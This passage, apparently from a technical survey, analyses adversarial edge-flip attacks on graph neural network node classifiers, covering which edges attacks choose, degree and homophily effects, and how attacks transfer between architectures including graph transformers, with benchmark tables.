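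A surrogate avoids this because the attacker runs every trial on their own model. Its main drawback is the data it needs. Nettack's surrogate, for example, required the labels of 20% of the nodes. An attacker without those labels might use the victim's predictions on the unaltered graph instead. On Cora that would take about 540 single-node queries, as many as the bandit attack uses on 11 targets, but no flips. The attacker can then reuse the surrogate for every further target. *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of nodes and edges, also uses a surrogate and sends the victim no queries, but its training requires the neighbourhoods and labels of a whole batch of targets.

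Surrogate attacks can also match the bandit attack's success rate. SGA succeeded on 82% of targets on Cora-ML with a budget equal to the target's degree and no queries. The comparison is rough because the targets and budgets differ, but it suggests that an attacker with enough data for a surrogate gains little from the bandit attack. A few queries could still help after a long search on the surrogate, where evaluations take only computing time. The attacker could query the victim once for each of the best results to find one that works.

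## Which edges are flipped and why they matter

Attacks that search in different ways often pick the same kind of edge. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu and colleagues describe a finding by Wu, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the integrated-gradients attack in 2019. They measured the similarity of node features and found that many attacks connect the target to nodes whose features and labels differ from its own. Some defences therefore delete edges between dissimilar nodes.

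The low similarity between a target paper and the papers an attack links it to is partly a by-product of how a GCN derives topics from words. Linking the target to a paper whose words strongly favour another topic does more harm, and such a paper usually shares few words with the target. A paper with hardly any informative words is also dissimilar to the target, but linking to it does little harm.

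*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the journal version of the Nettack paper, presents such patterns as a first step towards detecting attacks. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu and colleagues tried to detect attacks with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, using up to 17 properties of the target and the network around it. With only the most informative property, its accuracy was as high as 0.98 for GradArgmax and above 0.75 for Nettack. Both attacks therefore change the network's structure in detectable ways, but Nettack is harder to detect.

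### Insertion against deletion

Two earlier single-flip experiments suggest roughly how often an attacker needs an insertion. Dai and colleagues tested deletions against a fixed GCN, and the best single deletion changed the label of about 12.7% of correctly labelled nodes on Cora and Citeseer, and about 10.1% on PubMed. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where Nettack could also insert edges, one flip succeeded on 28% to 34% of targets on the same graphs. If deletions worked no better in that benchmark, more than half of Nettack's successful flips must have been insertions. This estimate is rough because a fifth of the benchmark's targets were the correctly labelled nodes with the lowest margins, which are easier to attack.

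Ngo and colleagues also tested edge insertion and deletion separately in their simple baseline, L¹D-RND, which normally chooses between the two at random for each flip. To insert an edge, it draws a random set of nodes and links the target to the one with the most edges. To delete an edge, it draws a random set of the target's neighbours and disconnects the target from the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total of feature values. With a budget of five flips, both the insertion-only and deletion-only variants did better than completely random flips. Insertion alone was the strongest variant in many settings.

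Inserting an edge is not inherently more effective than deleting one. Suppose there are two classes and the model takes a plain average over the target and its neighbours. Each node has a score difference, which is positive if its words support the target's correct class. The sign of the target's margin then depends only on the sum of these differences. If the target and its four neighbours each have a difference of +1, the sum is 5. Deleting the edge to one neighbour reduces the sum to 4, and so does inserting an edge to a node with a difference of −1.

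Insertion has the advantage because the attacker can choose from many more nodes. A deletion can remove only an existing neighbour's support, and after four deletions the target still has its own +1. An insertion can add a neighbour with a difference of −6, which makes the sum negative in one flip. An average paper in Cora has four edges to delete and about 2,700 possible edges to insert. If 1% of papers had a difference of −6 or lower, the attacker could choose from about 27 insertions that each succeed alone. On OGB-arXiv, the figures are about 14 edges to delete and more than 169,000 to insert.

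Deletions can still be useful after an insertion. In the four-node graph from the Nettack section, deleting t–a had no effect at first but changed the label once t had a neighbour from the other class.

### How much weight one neighbour gets

Because a GCN averages over a node's neighbours, one strongly opposed neighbour can outweigh several that mildly support the correct label. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chen, Li and colleagues attributed the GCN's vulnerability to this weighted mean in a 2021 paper. A single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, whereas a median does not depend on how extreme that value is.

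A new neighbour's weight falls as the target's degree rises. The table gives this weight for one mixing step. The plain average includes the target itself, and the GCN columns use the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}$ from Â. The count of the new neighbour's links includes the new edge.

| Target's links before the flip | Plain average | GCN, new neighbour has 2 links | GCN, new neighbour has 100 links |
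|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.010 |

Suppose again that the target and its old neighbours all have a difference of +1. In a plain average, the new neighbour needs a difference below −3 to change the label of a target with two links, below −11 for ten links and below −101 for a hundred. Targets with more links are therefore harder to flip. In the benchmark, the average misclassification rate on Cora under three attacks likewise fell from 0.88 for targets with one link to 0.31 for targets with ten.

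In a GCN, the threshold also depends on the neighbours' degrees. If the old neighbours have four links each, a new neighbour with two links needs a difference below about −2.4, −8.2 or −78, while one with 100 links needs a difference below about −14, −48 or −450. In this one-step calculation, the node with two links is therefore nearly six times as effective as the node with 100 links if their words are equally opposed to the correct class.

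### Why low-degree nodes make stronger levers

In *DeepInsight*, Zhu and colleagues similarly infer from Nettack's formula for two mixing steps that Nettack tends to link the target to low-degree nodes and to increase the number of neighbours it shares with other nodes. In the formula, the weight of node v for the target t is a sum over the two-step routes between them, multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}$. This factor is larger when v has few links, and a route counts for more when its middle node has few links. Each shared neighbour adds another route.

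But a hub also passes on its neighbours' words, which the one-step calculation leaves out. Suppose the target has four links after the insertion, and the new neighbour's other neighbours have four links each and no other route to the target. The table shows how the weight that the new edge brings is divided between the new neighbour and those other neighbours.

| Links of the new neighbour | Weight of its own words | Combined weight of the nodes behind it | Total |
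|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.221 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.196 | 0.205 |

The totals are almost the same, but a low-degree node puts nearly all of the weight on words that the attacker selected from thousands of candidates, while a hub spreads it over 99 other nodes, whose words partly cancel out. A hub surrounded by papers on one wrong topic could still be a good choice, but the attacker usually has more suitable candidates among low-degree nodes. Low-degree nodes do have a small drawback, because part of the target's own signal travels to the new neighbour and back. This adds 0.100 to the target's own weight if the neighbour has one link, but only 0.002 if it has 100.

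The best place for a change depends on the attacker's goal. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) studied feature changes meant to shift a linear GCN's outputs across the whole graph. The best such attack changes a node's features by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, so hubs get the largest changes. Changing a hub affects many nodes because it passes its features to them, but this doesn't help an attacker with only one target.

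### GOttack: choosing nodes by their role

GOttack, from a 2025 paper by Alom, Ngo and colleagues, uses graph structure to shorten the list of candidates. It describes a node's role through orbits, which are sets of interchangeable positions in a small subgraph. In a chain of three nodes, for example, the two ends form one orbit and the middle forms another. A node that is often an end and rarely a middle has a different role from a hub, even if both have the same label.

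GOttack groups nodes by these roles and considers new neighbours only from selected groups. It then scores the remaining edges with the surrogate loss, whereas Nettack scores every possible edge. Ngo and colleagues, a group that includes all four of GOttack's creators, compared the two attacks on a fixed GCN with one flip per target. The times are for 50 targets.

| Graph | Misclassified, GOttack | Misclassified, Nettack | Time, GOttack | Time, Nettack |
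|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.1 s | 19.7 s |
| Citeseer | 25.6% | 28.1% | 6.4 s | 22.8 s |
| PubMed | 35.9% | 33.7% | 153.8 s | 423.8 s |

GOttack is two to four times as fast, and the differences in success are smaller than the reported spreads of 3 to 7 points, so the candidates it discards seldom include a much better flip. This fits the idea that many nodes are interchangeable as harmful neighbours and an attacker can partly recognize them from their position in the graph.

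GOttack uses the surrogate to make the final choice, and the surrogate takes words and classes into account, so GOttack doesn't show that position is enough. Mafi and colleagues describe its structural information as an auxiliary scoring signal. A clearer test would compare attacks that use a random node from the selected groups with attacks that use a random node from the whole graph.

### The homophily argument

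The preference for neighbours with other labels follows from a theorem by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*. They prove that, on a homophilous graph, a single edge flip can raise the attack loss only if it makes the graph less homophilous, either by adding an edge between classes or by removing one within a class. They also prove that direct flips raise the loss more than indirect ones.

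The proof concerns an evasion attack on a simplified model and graph:

- The model is a two-layer linear GNN that takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours.
- All nodes of a class have the same features, which consist of a signal for that class and a constant background.
- Every node has the same fraction h of neighbours in its own class, and its other neighbours are spread evenly over the remaining classes.
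- The nodes around the training nodes all have the same degree.

If all nodes in a class have identical features, the attacker can choose only the new neighbour's class and degree. Suppose there are seven classes and each node has four links, 80% of them to its own class (h = 0.8). After one averaging step, a node's features are 84% from its own class and less than 3% from each other class. Linking the target to another node in its own class would mostly add support for the correct label, so the attacker has to link it to a different class.

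Real papers on the same topic use different words, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Cora. An unusual paper with the target's label could have words that favour another class, and linking to it might be an effective attack that raises homophily. Zhu and colleagues report that their findings also hold in experiments on real graphs. They found that the theory explains the attacks better when it uses the GNN's predicted classes instead of the true labels, which makes sense because the GNN is never given the true labels of the test nodes.

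Zhu and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem is false. Many flips make a graph less homophilous without doing much damage. DICE, for example, makes only flips that reduce homophily, and it barely affected the GCN in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

#### When the rule reverses

On heterophilous graphs, which added links hurt the target depends on degree. Suppose there are five classes, homophily h is zero, and a page has 80 links. After one averaging step, the page's own class makes up only 1/81, or 1.2%, of its mixture, while each other class makes up 24.7%. Linking the target to this page therefore mostly brings in classes other than the page's own, which hurts the target if the page shares its label and may help it otherwise.

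A page with two links behaves differently because its own class makes up a third of its mixture and each other class only a sixth, so an attacker using this page needs a page from another class, as on a homophilous graph.

Zhu and colleagues give exact conditions for a target of degree d, a new or removed neighbour of degree $d_a$, and |Y| classes. If d is at most |Y| − 2, only flips that reduce homophily work. For a larger d, the rule reverses when

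$$d_a\ge\frac{(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{d-|Y|+2}\quad\text{and}\quad h<\frac{d_a(d-|Y|+2)-(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{(d+1)|Y|d_a}.$$

Squirrel has five classes, and its pages have about 83 links on average. For a target with 83 links, the first condition requires only that the neighbour have at least five links. If the neighbour also has 83, the second condition requires h to be below 0.18. With five equally large classes, random links would give an h of 0.20. The reversal therefore applies only if same-class links are rarer than chance, which is a stricter condition than most neighbours having different labels.

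### What the heterophilous results show

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows a partial test on Squirrel and Chameleon. The table gives the share of targets that a fixed GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Squirrel, Δ = 1 | Squirrel, Δ = 5 | Chameleon, Δ = 1 | Chameleon, Δ = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PR-BCD | 69.9% | 73.1% | 58.0% | 73.5% |
| FGA | 62.4% | 71.6% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| SGA | 52.0% | 66.8% | 45.5% | 55.3% |
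| PGD | 47.7% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| L¹D-RND | 24.9% | 71.5% | 21.9% | 66.5% |
| GOttack | 13.3% | 13.6% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| Nettack | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The benchmark results don't include the labels of the nodes that each attack joined, but two attacks provide indirect evidence. SGA adds edges only to nodes of the strongest wrong class, although it can also delete edges, and its first flip succeeds on about half the targets. L¹D-RND links the target to hubs regardless of their labels, and two flips succeed on 64.5% of targets on Squirrel. If only hubs from the target's own class did damage, and the five classes were about equally large, two insertions would include at least one such hub 36% of the time. Both results suggest that links to other classes work on Squirrel too, so the reversed rule probably doesn't describe this GCN.

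One flip also does far more damage than the dilution calculation suggests. In a plain average, a new neighbour of a page with 83 links would have a weight of 1.2%. This might be because the GCN has very small margins on these graphs, or because it isn't averaging. Ngo and colleagues used validation data to choose each victim's settings, which included whether to combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. With a maximum, one neighbour can determine an entry of the hidden vector however many links the target has.

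#### Nettack's failure

Nettack has the best average rank on the homophilous graphs but the second worst on the heterophilous ones. Ngo and colleagues report this drop without establishing a cause. Their results do make several explanations unlikely:

- The targets are not inherently robust, since one flip by PR-BCD or FGA causes the GCN to misclassify most of them.
- Greedy search can't be responsible at Δ = 1, because there are no combinations to miss.
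- A linear surrogate alone doesn't explain the failure, because SGA also uses one and succeeds on 52.0% of targets on Squirrel.
- Nettack's degree filter is probably not the cause either. One flip barely changes the degree distribution of 5,201 nodes, so the filter should exclude few candidates.

Nettack considers more candidates than GOttack, so with the same surrogate its choice should have at least as high a surrogate loss as GOttack's. But GOttack's choice succeeds seven times as often on Squirrel, so the edges that the surrogate ranks highest are probably poor choices against the actual victim. One possible reason is that Â favours low-degree neighbours, an advantage that would disappear if the victim combined neighbours by taking their maximum. However, FGA also uses a GCN as its surrogate and does well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

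Another possibility is that L¹D-RND chooses randomly between insertion and deletion once per run, rather than separately for each target. With one flip on Squirrel, its success rate is 24.9%, with a spread of 33.1 points over 15 runs. If the choices were independent, the average over 50 targets would vary much less. The figures would fit if a third of the runs inserted an edge for every target and succeeded about 72% of the time, while the others deleted one and succeeded about 1.5% of the time. The Chameleon figures fit the same split, with rates of about 63% and 1%.

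If this reading is right, deletions are almost useless on these graphs, and Nettack's 1.9% is close to what deletions alone would achieve. Nettack might therefore be deleting edges, or inserting ones that are just as ineffective. Other explanations could fit the same numbers, but a list of the edges Nettack flipped on Squirrel, with the degrees and labels of their endpoints, would show whether this one is correct.

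## Transfer between architectures

Surrogate attacks such as Nettack, SGA and Blackknife compute their flips on one model and use them against another, which may have a different architecture. An attacker who doesn't query the victim model can't test the flips first, so the attack works only if the flips transfer.

### Why the same flip can fool several models

Because most node classifiers combine neighbours' features, a new neighbour whose features strongly indicate another class affects the target's scores in nearly every architecture, though more in some than in others.

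Take the earlier two-class example, in which the target and its four neighbours each have a score difference of +1 in favour of the correct class. Each neighbour has four links. The attacker may link the target to one of three papers, whose link counts include the new link:

- a mildly opposed paper, with a difference of −4 and two links
- a hub, with a difference of −8 and 100 links
- a strongly opposed paper, with a difference of −15 and two links

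The table gives the target's margin after one mixing step. The GraphSAGE model adds the target's own difference to the average over its neighbours. In the first GAT, all nodes receive equal attention. In the second, the new neighbour's attention score is 1 lower than the others, so it receives 37% as much weight as each of them.

| Victim | Mildly opposed paper | Hub | Strongly opposed paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
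| GCN | −0.05 | 0.57 | −2.64 |
| GIN | 1.00 | −3.00 | −10.00 |
| GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| GAT, equal attention | 0.17 | −0.50 | −1.67 |
| GAT, less attention to the new neighbour | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

Only the signs can be compared between rows, because the models use different scales. The strongly opposed paper fools all five models. Without that paper, an attacker with a GCN surrogate would choose the mildly opposed paper, which fools only the GCN. The hub would fool the GIN and the first GAT, but the GCN surrogate ranks it last.

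Edge flips that barely change the surrogate's prediction are less likely to transfer than flips that change it by a wide margin. This is why the extra flips Nettack makes after the surrogate's prediction has changed are useful.

### What weakens transfer

#### Sums in place of averages

In this example, a GIN and a plain average always give the same label, because dividing a sum by the number of terms doesn't change its sign. The GIN differs from the GCN because it has no degree normalization, so it counts the hub in full, while the GCN gives it a weight of only 0.04.

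The size of the sum can also matter when trained layers follow. Suppose the next layer adds a constant 0.5 in favour of the correct class, and the new neighbour has a difference of −6. The average is −0.17, so the constant restores the correct label, but the sum is −1, so the GIN still mislabels the target.

#### The target's own features

In GraphSAGE, a new link changes the neighbourhood average but doesn't dilute the target's own words, which stay separate until the next trained layer. In the example, the new neighbour needs a difference below −9 to make GraphSAGE misclassify the target, compared with −5 for a plain average that includes the target. If training gave the target's own difference three times as much weight, the threshold would be −19.

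This protection is weaker when the node's own features predict its class poorly, because training then puts more weight on the neighbours and the attacker's link has more effect on the classification.

#### Attention

A GAT can give a new neighbour either less or more weight than a GCN does. If the new neighbour's attention score were 1 higher than the others instead of 1 lower, its weight would be 35%, and a difference below −1.84 would be enough to make the model misclassify the node.

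GAT computes the score for target i and neighbour j as

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(u_i+v_j),$$

where $u_i$ depends only on the target's features and $v_j$ only on the neighbour's. LeakyReLU is an increasing function, so every target ranks the same set of neighbours in the same order. A node with a high $v_j$ therefore gets a large share of the attention wherever an attacker links it. An attacker with the GAT's parameters can look for such nodes among those that oppose the correct class, but a GCN surrogate contains no information about $v_j$. The ranking applies to one attention head (one set of attention weights), and a GAT usually has several.

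#### Greater depth

A victim model with more layers than the two-layer surrogate also uses features from more distant nodes, which leaves less weight for the node the attacker chose.

If every node has four links after the flip and the graph has no loops near the target, each mixing step in a GCN gives a weight of one fifth to the node itself and to each neighbour. The weight of the new neighbour's own words then falls from 8% after two steps to 5.1% after four, while the nodes behind it gain influence. Those nodes support the attack if they are on the same topic as the new neighbour, but weaken it if they are on the target's topic. A two-layer surrogate can't tell which case applies to nodes beyond the new neighbour's immediate links.

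### Nettack on three models in 2018

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack's flips on a GCN, Column Network (CLN) and DeepWalk. They class CLN, like GCN, as a graph convolutional method. DeepWalk ignores node features and learns a vector for each node from random walks on the graph, and a logistic regression then predicts the node's label from that vector.

These historical results measure poisoning, because all three models were retrained on each altered graph. The table gives the share of targets that each model still labelled correctly.

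| Graph | Attack | GCN | CLN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora-ML | none | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Cora-ML | Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Cora-ML | Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | none | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Citeseer | Nettack, direct | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | Nettack, influencer | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Polblogs | none | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
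| Polblogs | Nettack, direct | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Polblogs | Nettack, influencer | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

On Cora-ML, Nettack's direct attack removed 99% of the GCN's accuracy on the targets, 98% of DeepWalk's and 80% of CLN's. The DeepWalk result is surprising because Nettack chooses edges partly by the words in the papers they connect, which DeepWalk doesn't use. A likely explanation is that papers with very different words also tend to be in different parts of the citation network, so linking them causes errors even in a model that uses only links.

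Evasion attacks do not apply directly to DeepWalk. Its node vectors are its trained parameters, so changing an edge has no effect until someone retrains the vectors.

Nettack transferred least well to CLN on Polblogs, where 47% of targets were still classified correctly. Random links to nodes of the other class left 56% correct there, so Nettack lowered accuracy by only 9 points more than random links did. The difference was 35 points on Cora-ML, where random links left 52% correct. The influencer attack on Polblogs appears to have improved DeepWalk's performance, as its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.91.

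The generous budget of the target's degree plus two also makes transfer easier than it would be with one or two flips.

### The 2026 benchmark by victim

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues tested attacks of one to five edge flips against fixed models. Its undefended victims were a GCN, a GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, a network that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours. For every victim, SGA used SGC as its surrogate, and the other surrogate-based attacks used a GCN.

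Most of Nettack's effect transferred between architectures. On average across three homophilous graphs and all five budgets, it caused the GCN to mislabel 51.2% of targets, the GIN 48.5% and GraphSAGE 44.8%.

GraphSAGE's lower average comes largely from PubMed. With four flips there, Nettack succeeded on 42.9% of targets against GraphSAGE and 58.7% against the GCN. With five flips on Cora, it succeeded on 63.7% against both GraphSAGE and the GCN, 65.2% against the GIN, and 68.8% against PNA. GraphSAGE's separate treatment of the node's own features may protect it, but not enough to withstand five flips on Cora.

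PR-BCD's success depended much more on the victim model. When the victim was a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of the 15 combinations of graph and budget. The next table gives each attack's average rank among the seven attacks, where 1 is the strongest.

| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nettack | 2.20 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| PR-BCD | 2.47 | 3.73 | 3.93 | 4.60 |
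| FGA | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 3.87 |

PR-BCD generally falls behind FGA on the three other architectures, although the difference on GIN is small. With two flips on Cora, however, it beat FGA on GraphSAGE (35.5% to 31.1%) and PNA (43.1% to 40.4%). With five flips, FGA led on both GraphSAGE (55.3% to 51.1%) and PNA (62.8% to 52.1%).

One possible reason is that PR-BCD optimizes its flips jointly, so some may be useful only in combination. If the victim responds differently to one flip, the others may become less useful too. FGA instead adds each flip because it looks useful on the current graph. A small budget allows few combinations, so this difference would matter less. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, and the five-flip results have spreads of 7 to 11 points, so the pattern could be due to chance.

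#### Architecture and tuning

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of sums, averages or depth. Tuning chose how the GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE combine neighbours, so a "GIN" in the results may average them and a "GCN" may sum them. The GIN and PNA could also have three to five layers, while the GCN and GraphSAGE could have two to four.

Tuning can matter as much as architecture. It changed the attacks' misclassification rates by 5.2 points on average, more than the 3.7-point gap between GIN and GraphSAGE under Nettack. On PubMed, the attacks were often less effective against tuned models, especially GraphSAGE, so GraphSAGE's good result there may be partly due to its settings.

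### Telling poor transfer from robustness

When an attack computed on a GCN fails on another model, the other model may be robust, or the attacker may have chosen the wrong flips for it. In the example with three papers, flipping the edge to the mildly opposed paper did not change the GIN's prediction, but flipping the edge to the hub did. Testing only the flip selected using the GCN would have made the GIN look robust.

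A victim can remain accurate under transferred edge flips because the attack transfers poorly or because the victim is robust. Two comparisons can separate these causes. The first compares the victim's accuracy under flips computed on the GCN with its accuracy under flips computed on the victim itself, using the same budget and targets. The difference is the loss from imperfect transfer. The second compares the best attacks on each of the two victims, which measures the difference in their robustness. A 2024 robustness study by Wu and colleagues proposes an accuracy-based transferability rate for comparing how adversarial examples carry over between GNNs.

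Ngo and colleagues computed PR-BCD directly on defended victims and report only marginal differences from computing it on a GCN surrogate. This could mean that the surrogate's flips transferred well, or that PR-BCD had trouble finding good flips on the defended models. For the undefended victims, they used the same surrogate throughout.

The simple baseline L¹D-RND gives some indirect evidence, because it uses no surrogate from which an attack could transfer. This table shows the share of Cora targets that each fixed model mislabelled after two flips.

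| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 43.1% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| SGA | 44.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| L¹D-RND | 22.5% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 41.6% |

All five surrogate attacks do worse on the GIN and GraphSAGE than on the GCN, but the baseline, L¹D-RND, does better. On GraphSAGE, it matches or beats three of the five. If GraphSAGE were simply more robust, L¹D-RND should have done worse on it too, so at least part of the surrogate attacks' decline is probably a transfer loss.

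However, L¹D-RND isn't a neutral control, because the other models lack the GCN's degree normalization and may be particularly sensitive to the hubs it adds. The results are also noisy, with spreads of 7 to 15 points for the baseline. In addition, each victim model has its own targets, chosen from the nodes it labels correctly.

#### Two cases that look different

On Chameleon, the results suggest poor transfer in one case and some robustness in the other. These are the misclassification rates after five flips:

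| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PR-BCD | 73.5% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| FGA | 61.1% | 54.9% | 40.8% |
| L¹D-RND | 66.5% | 62.9% | 49.5% |
| Nettack | 6.3% | 12.0% | 15.7% |

PR-BCD loses almost 35 points when the victim is a GIN instead of a GCN, but L¹D-RND loses fewer than four. The GIN is clearly vulnerable, so PR-BCD's loss comes from its choice of flips. FGA and L¹D-RND also lose 17 to 20 points on GraphSAGE, so GraphSAGE may be more robust on this graph.

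Nettack, by contrast, is weakest against the GCN, the architecture its surrogate approximates, and more than twice as successful against GraphSAGE. On Squirrel, one flip succeeded on 19.1% of targets against GraphSAGE, about ten times the rate against the GCN. An attack therefore doesn't always transfer better to architectures that resemble its surrogate.

OGB-arXiv provides the clearest warning against judging a model by one transferred attack:

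| Attack | GCN, Δ = 1 | GCN, Δ = 5 | GraphSAGE, Δ = 1 | GraphSAGE, Δ = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

GraphSAGE appears more robust than the GCN under PR-BCD with five flips, but less robust under SGA. SGA fools GraphSAGE more than twice as often as PR-BCD does. These results come from a single data split, but the 43-point gap is far larger than the reported spreads of 2 to 6 points.

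### Attacking a GAT

Ngo and colleagues didn't include GAT among their undefended victims. They report that Li and colleagues originally tested SGA on GAT, but Li and colleagues retrained their victims, so neither study shows how often flips computed on a GCN fool a fixed GAT. A useful test would compute flips on the GCN and the GAT for the same targets, with budgets of one and five, and apply all of them to the GAT.

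An attacker with the GAT's parameters can avoid the transfer problem by computing gradients on the GAT itself. This is difficult because the GAT's softmax runs only over existing neighbours. If a program treats any edge with a positive weight as present, an edge with a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one with a weight of 1, so the gradient with respect to the weight is zero.

One solution is to include the edge weight in the softmax:

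$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{A'_{ij}\,e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k A'_{ik}\,e^{e_{ik}}}.$$

A GAT with weighted edges is the same as the ordinary GAT when every edge weight is zero or one. Between those values, a neighbour's share of the attention grows smoothly with its edge weight. Suppose the target and its four neighbours have equal attention scores, and the attacker adds a neighbour with the same score. The new neighbour gets 9% of the attention at an edge weight of 0.5 and 17% at a weight of 1. The attacker can therefore run PGD or PR-BCD on the weighted GAT as on a GCN, then check the final flips on the original model.

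### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, each node can attend to every other node, including nodes it has no link to. The basic attention mechanism doesn't use edges at all:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$, computed from the two nodes' features by learned transformations. No edge flip could fool a model with only this mechanism, but the model would also gain nothing from the graph. Practical designs therefore modify the attention or add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node is in the graph.

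Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, designed attacks for five such models. Edges affect each model in a different way:

| Model | How edges affect the prediction |
|---|---|
| Graphormer | A learned vector for each node degree and a learned attention bias for each shortest-path distance |
| SAN | Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs |
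| GRIT | The probabilities of random walks between pairs of nodes |
| GPS | Laplacian encodings, and a message-passing network that runs alongside the attention |
| Polynormer | GAT-style attention between neighbours, followed by attention between all nodes |

It is uncertain whether edge flips computed on a GCN will transfer to a graph transformer. In a GCN, a new link adds another node's word features to those the target aggregates. A transformer may already include those features, in which case the link only changes how much attention they receive. One link can also shorten the paths between many other pairs of nodes, so flips far from the target can also affect its classification.

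#### Making the encodings continuous

Existing gradient attacks can't run directly on these models because many of their components are defined only for edges that are either present or absent. Graphormer, for example, has a vector for degree 3 and another for degree 4, but none for degree 3.2. Foth and colleagues replace such components with continuous versions that meet three conditions. The relaxed model must give the same output as the original on any discrete graph. Its output must change continuously between graphs and have a gradient almost everywhere. It must not need much more time or memory than the original.

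For fractional degrees, they interpolate between the vectors for the two nearest whole degrees. If inserting an edge with a weight of 0.2 raises a node's degree from 3 to 3.2, the node receives 80% of the vector for degree 3 and 20% of the vector for degree 4.

For shortest paths, each edge gets a length of one divided by its weight. An edge with a weight of 1 has length 1, an edge with a weight of 0.5 has length 2, and an absent edge is infinitely long. The method then finds the shortest paths and interpolates between the learned biases for the nearest whole distances. This fits the idea that an edge with a small weight is unlikely to be in the final graph and should barely affect distances.

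When the attacker inserts an edge, the distance between its two nodes provides no gradient until the edge is shorter than the existing path. Suppose the nodes are three links apart. At a weight of 0.3, the new edge has length 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, so the distance stays at 3. The distance starts to fall only when the weight passes one third. At 0.4 it is 2.5, and the model uses a bias halfway between those for distances 2 and 3. Below one third, the degree vectors still provide a gradient, which may raise the weight far enough for the distance to start changing. Deletions don't have this problem, because lowering an edge's weight from 1 immediately makes it longer.

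The random-walk probabilities in GRIT are easier to handle because they are also defined for fractional edges. A walker follows each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. Laplacian encodings are harder to handle because they use the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates, which place closely connected nodes near each other. When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique, so a tiny change in one edge can change the encodings abruptly.

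#### How robust the transformers were

Foth and colleagues ran nine attacks, all against models with fixed parameters, and reported the strongest one at each budget. They conclude that graph transformers can be "catastrophically fragile" in many cases, and sometimes more fragile than message-passing networks such as the GCN. On two datasets, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy.

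That last result comes from models that labelled whole graphs and attacks that injected new nodes, so it doesn't measure edge flips on a node classifier. Of the four datasets, only CLUSTER involved node classification. The attack there was global, and the test was inductive, which rules out memorization.

Foth and colleagues also used their attacks for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked graphs as well as clean ones. This made the transformers substantially more robust. Foth and colleagues conclude that the flexibility of these models can let them learn to resist attacks much better than message-passing networks can.
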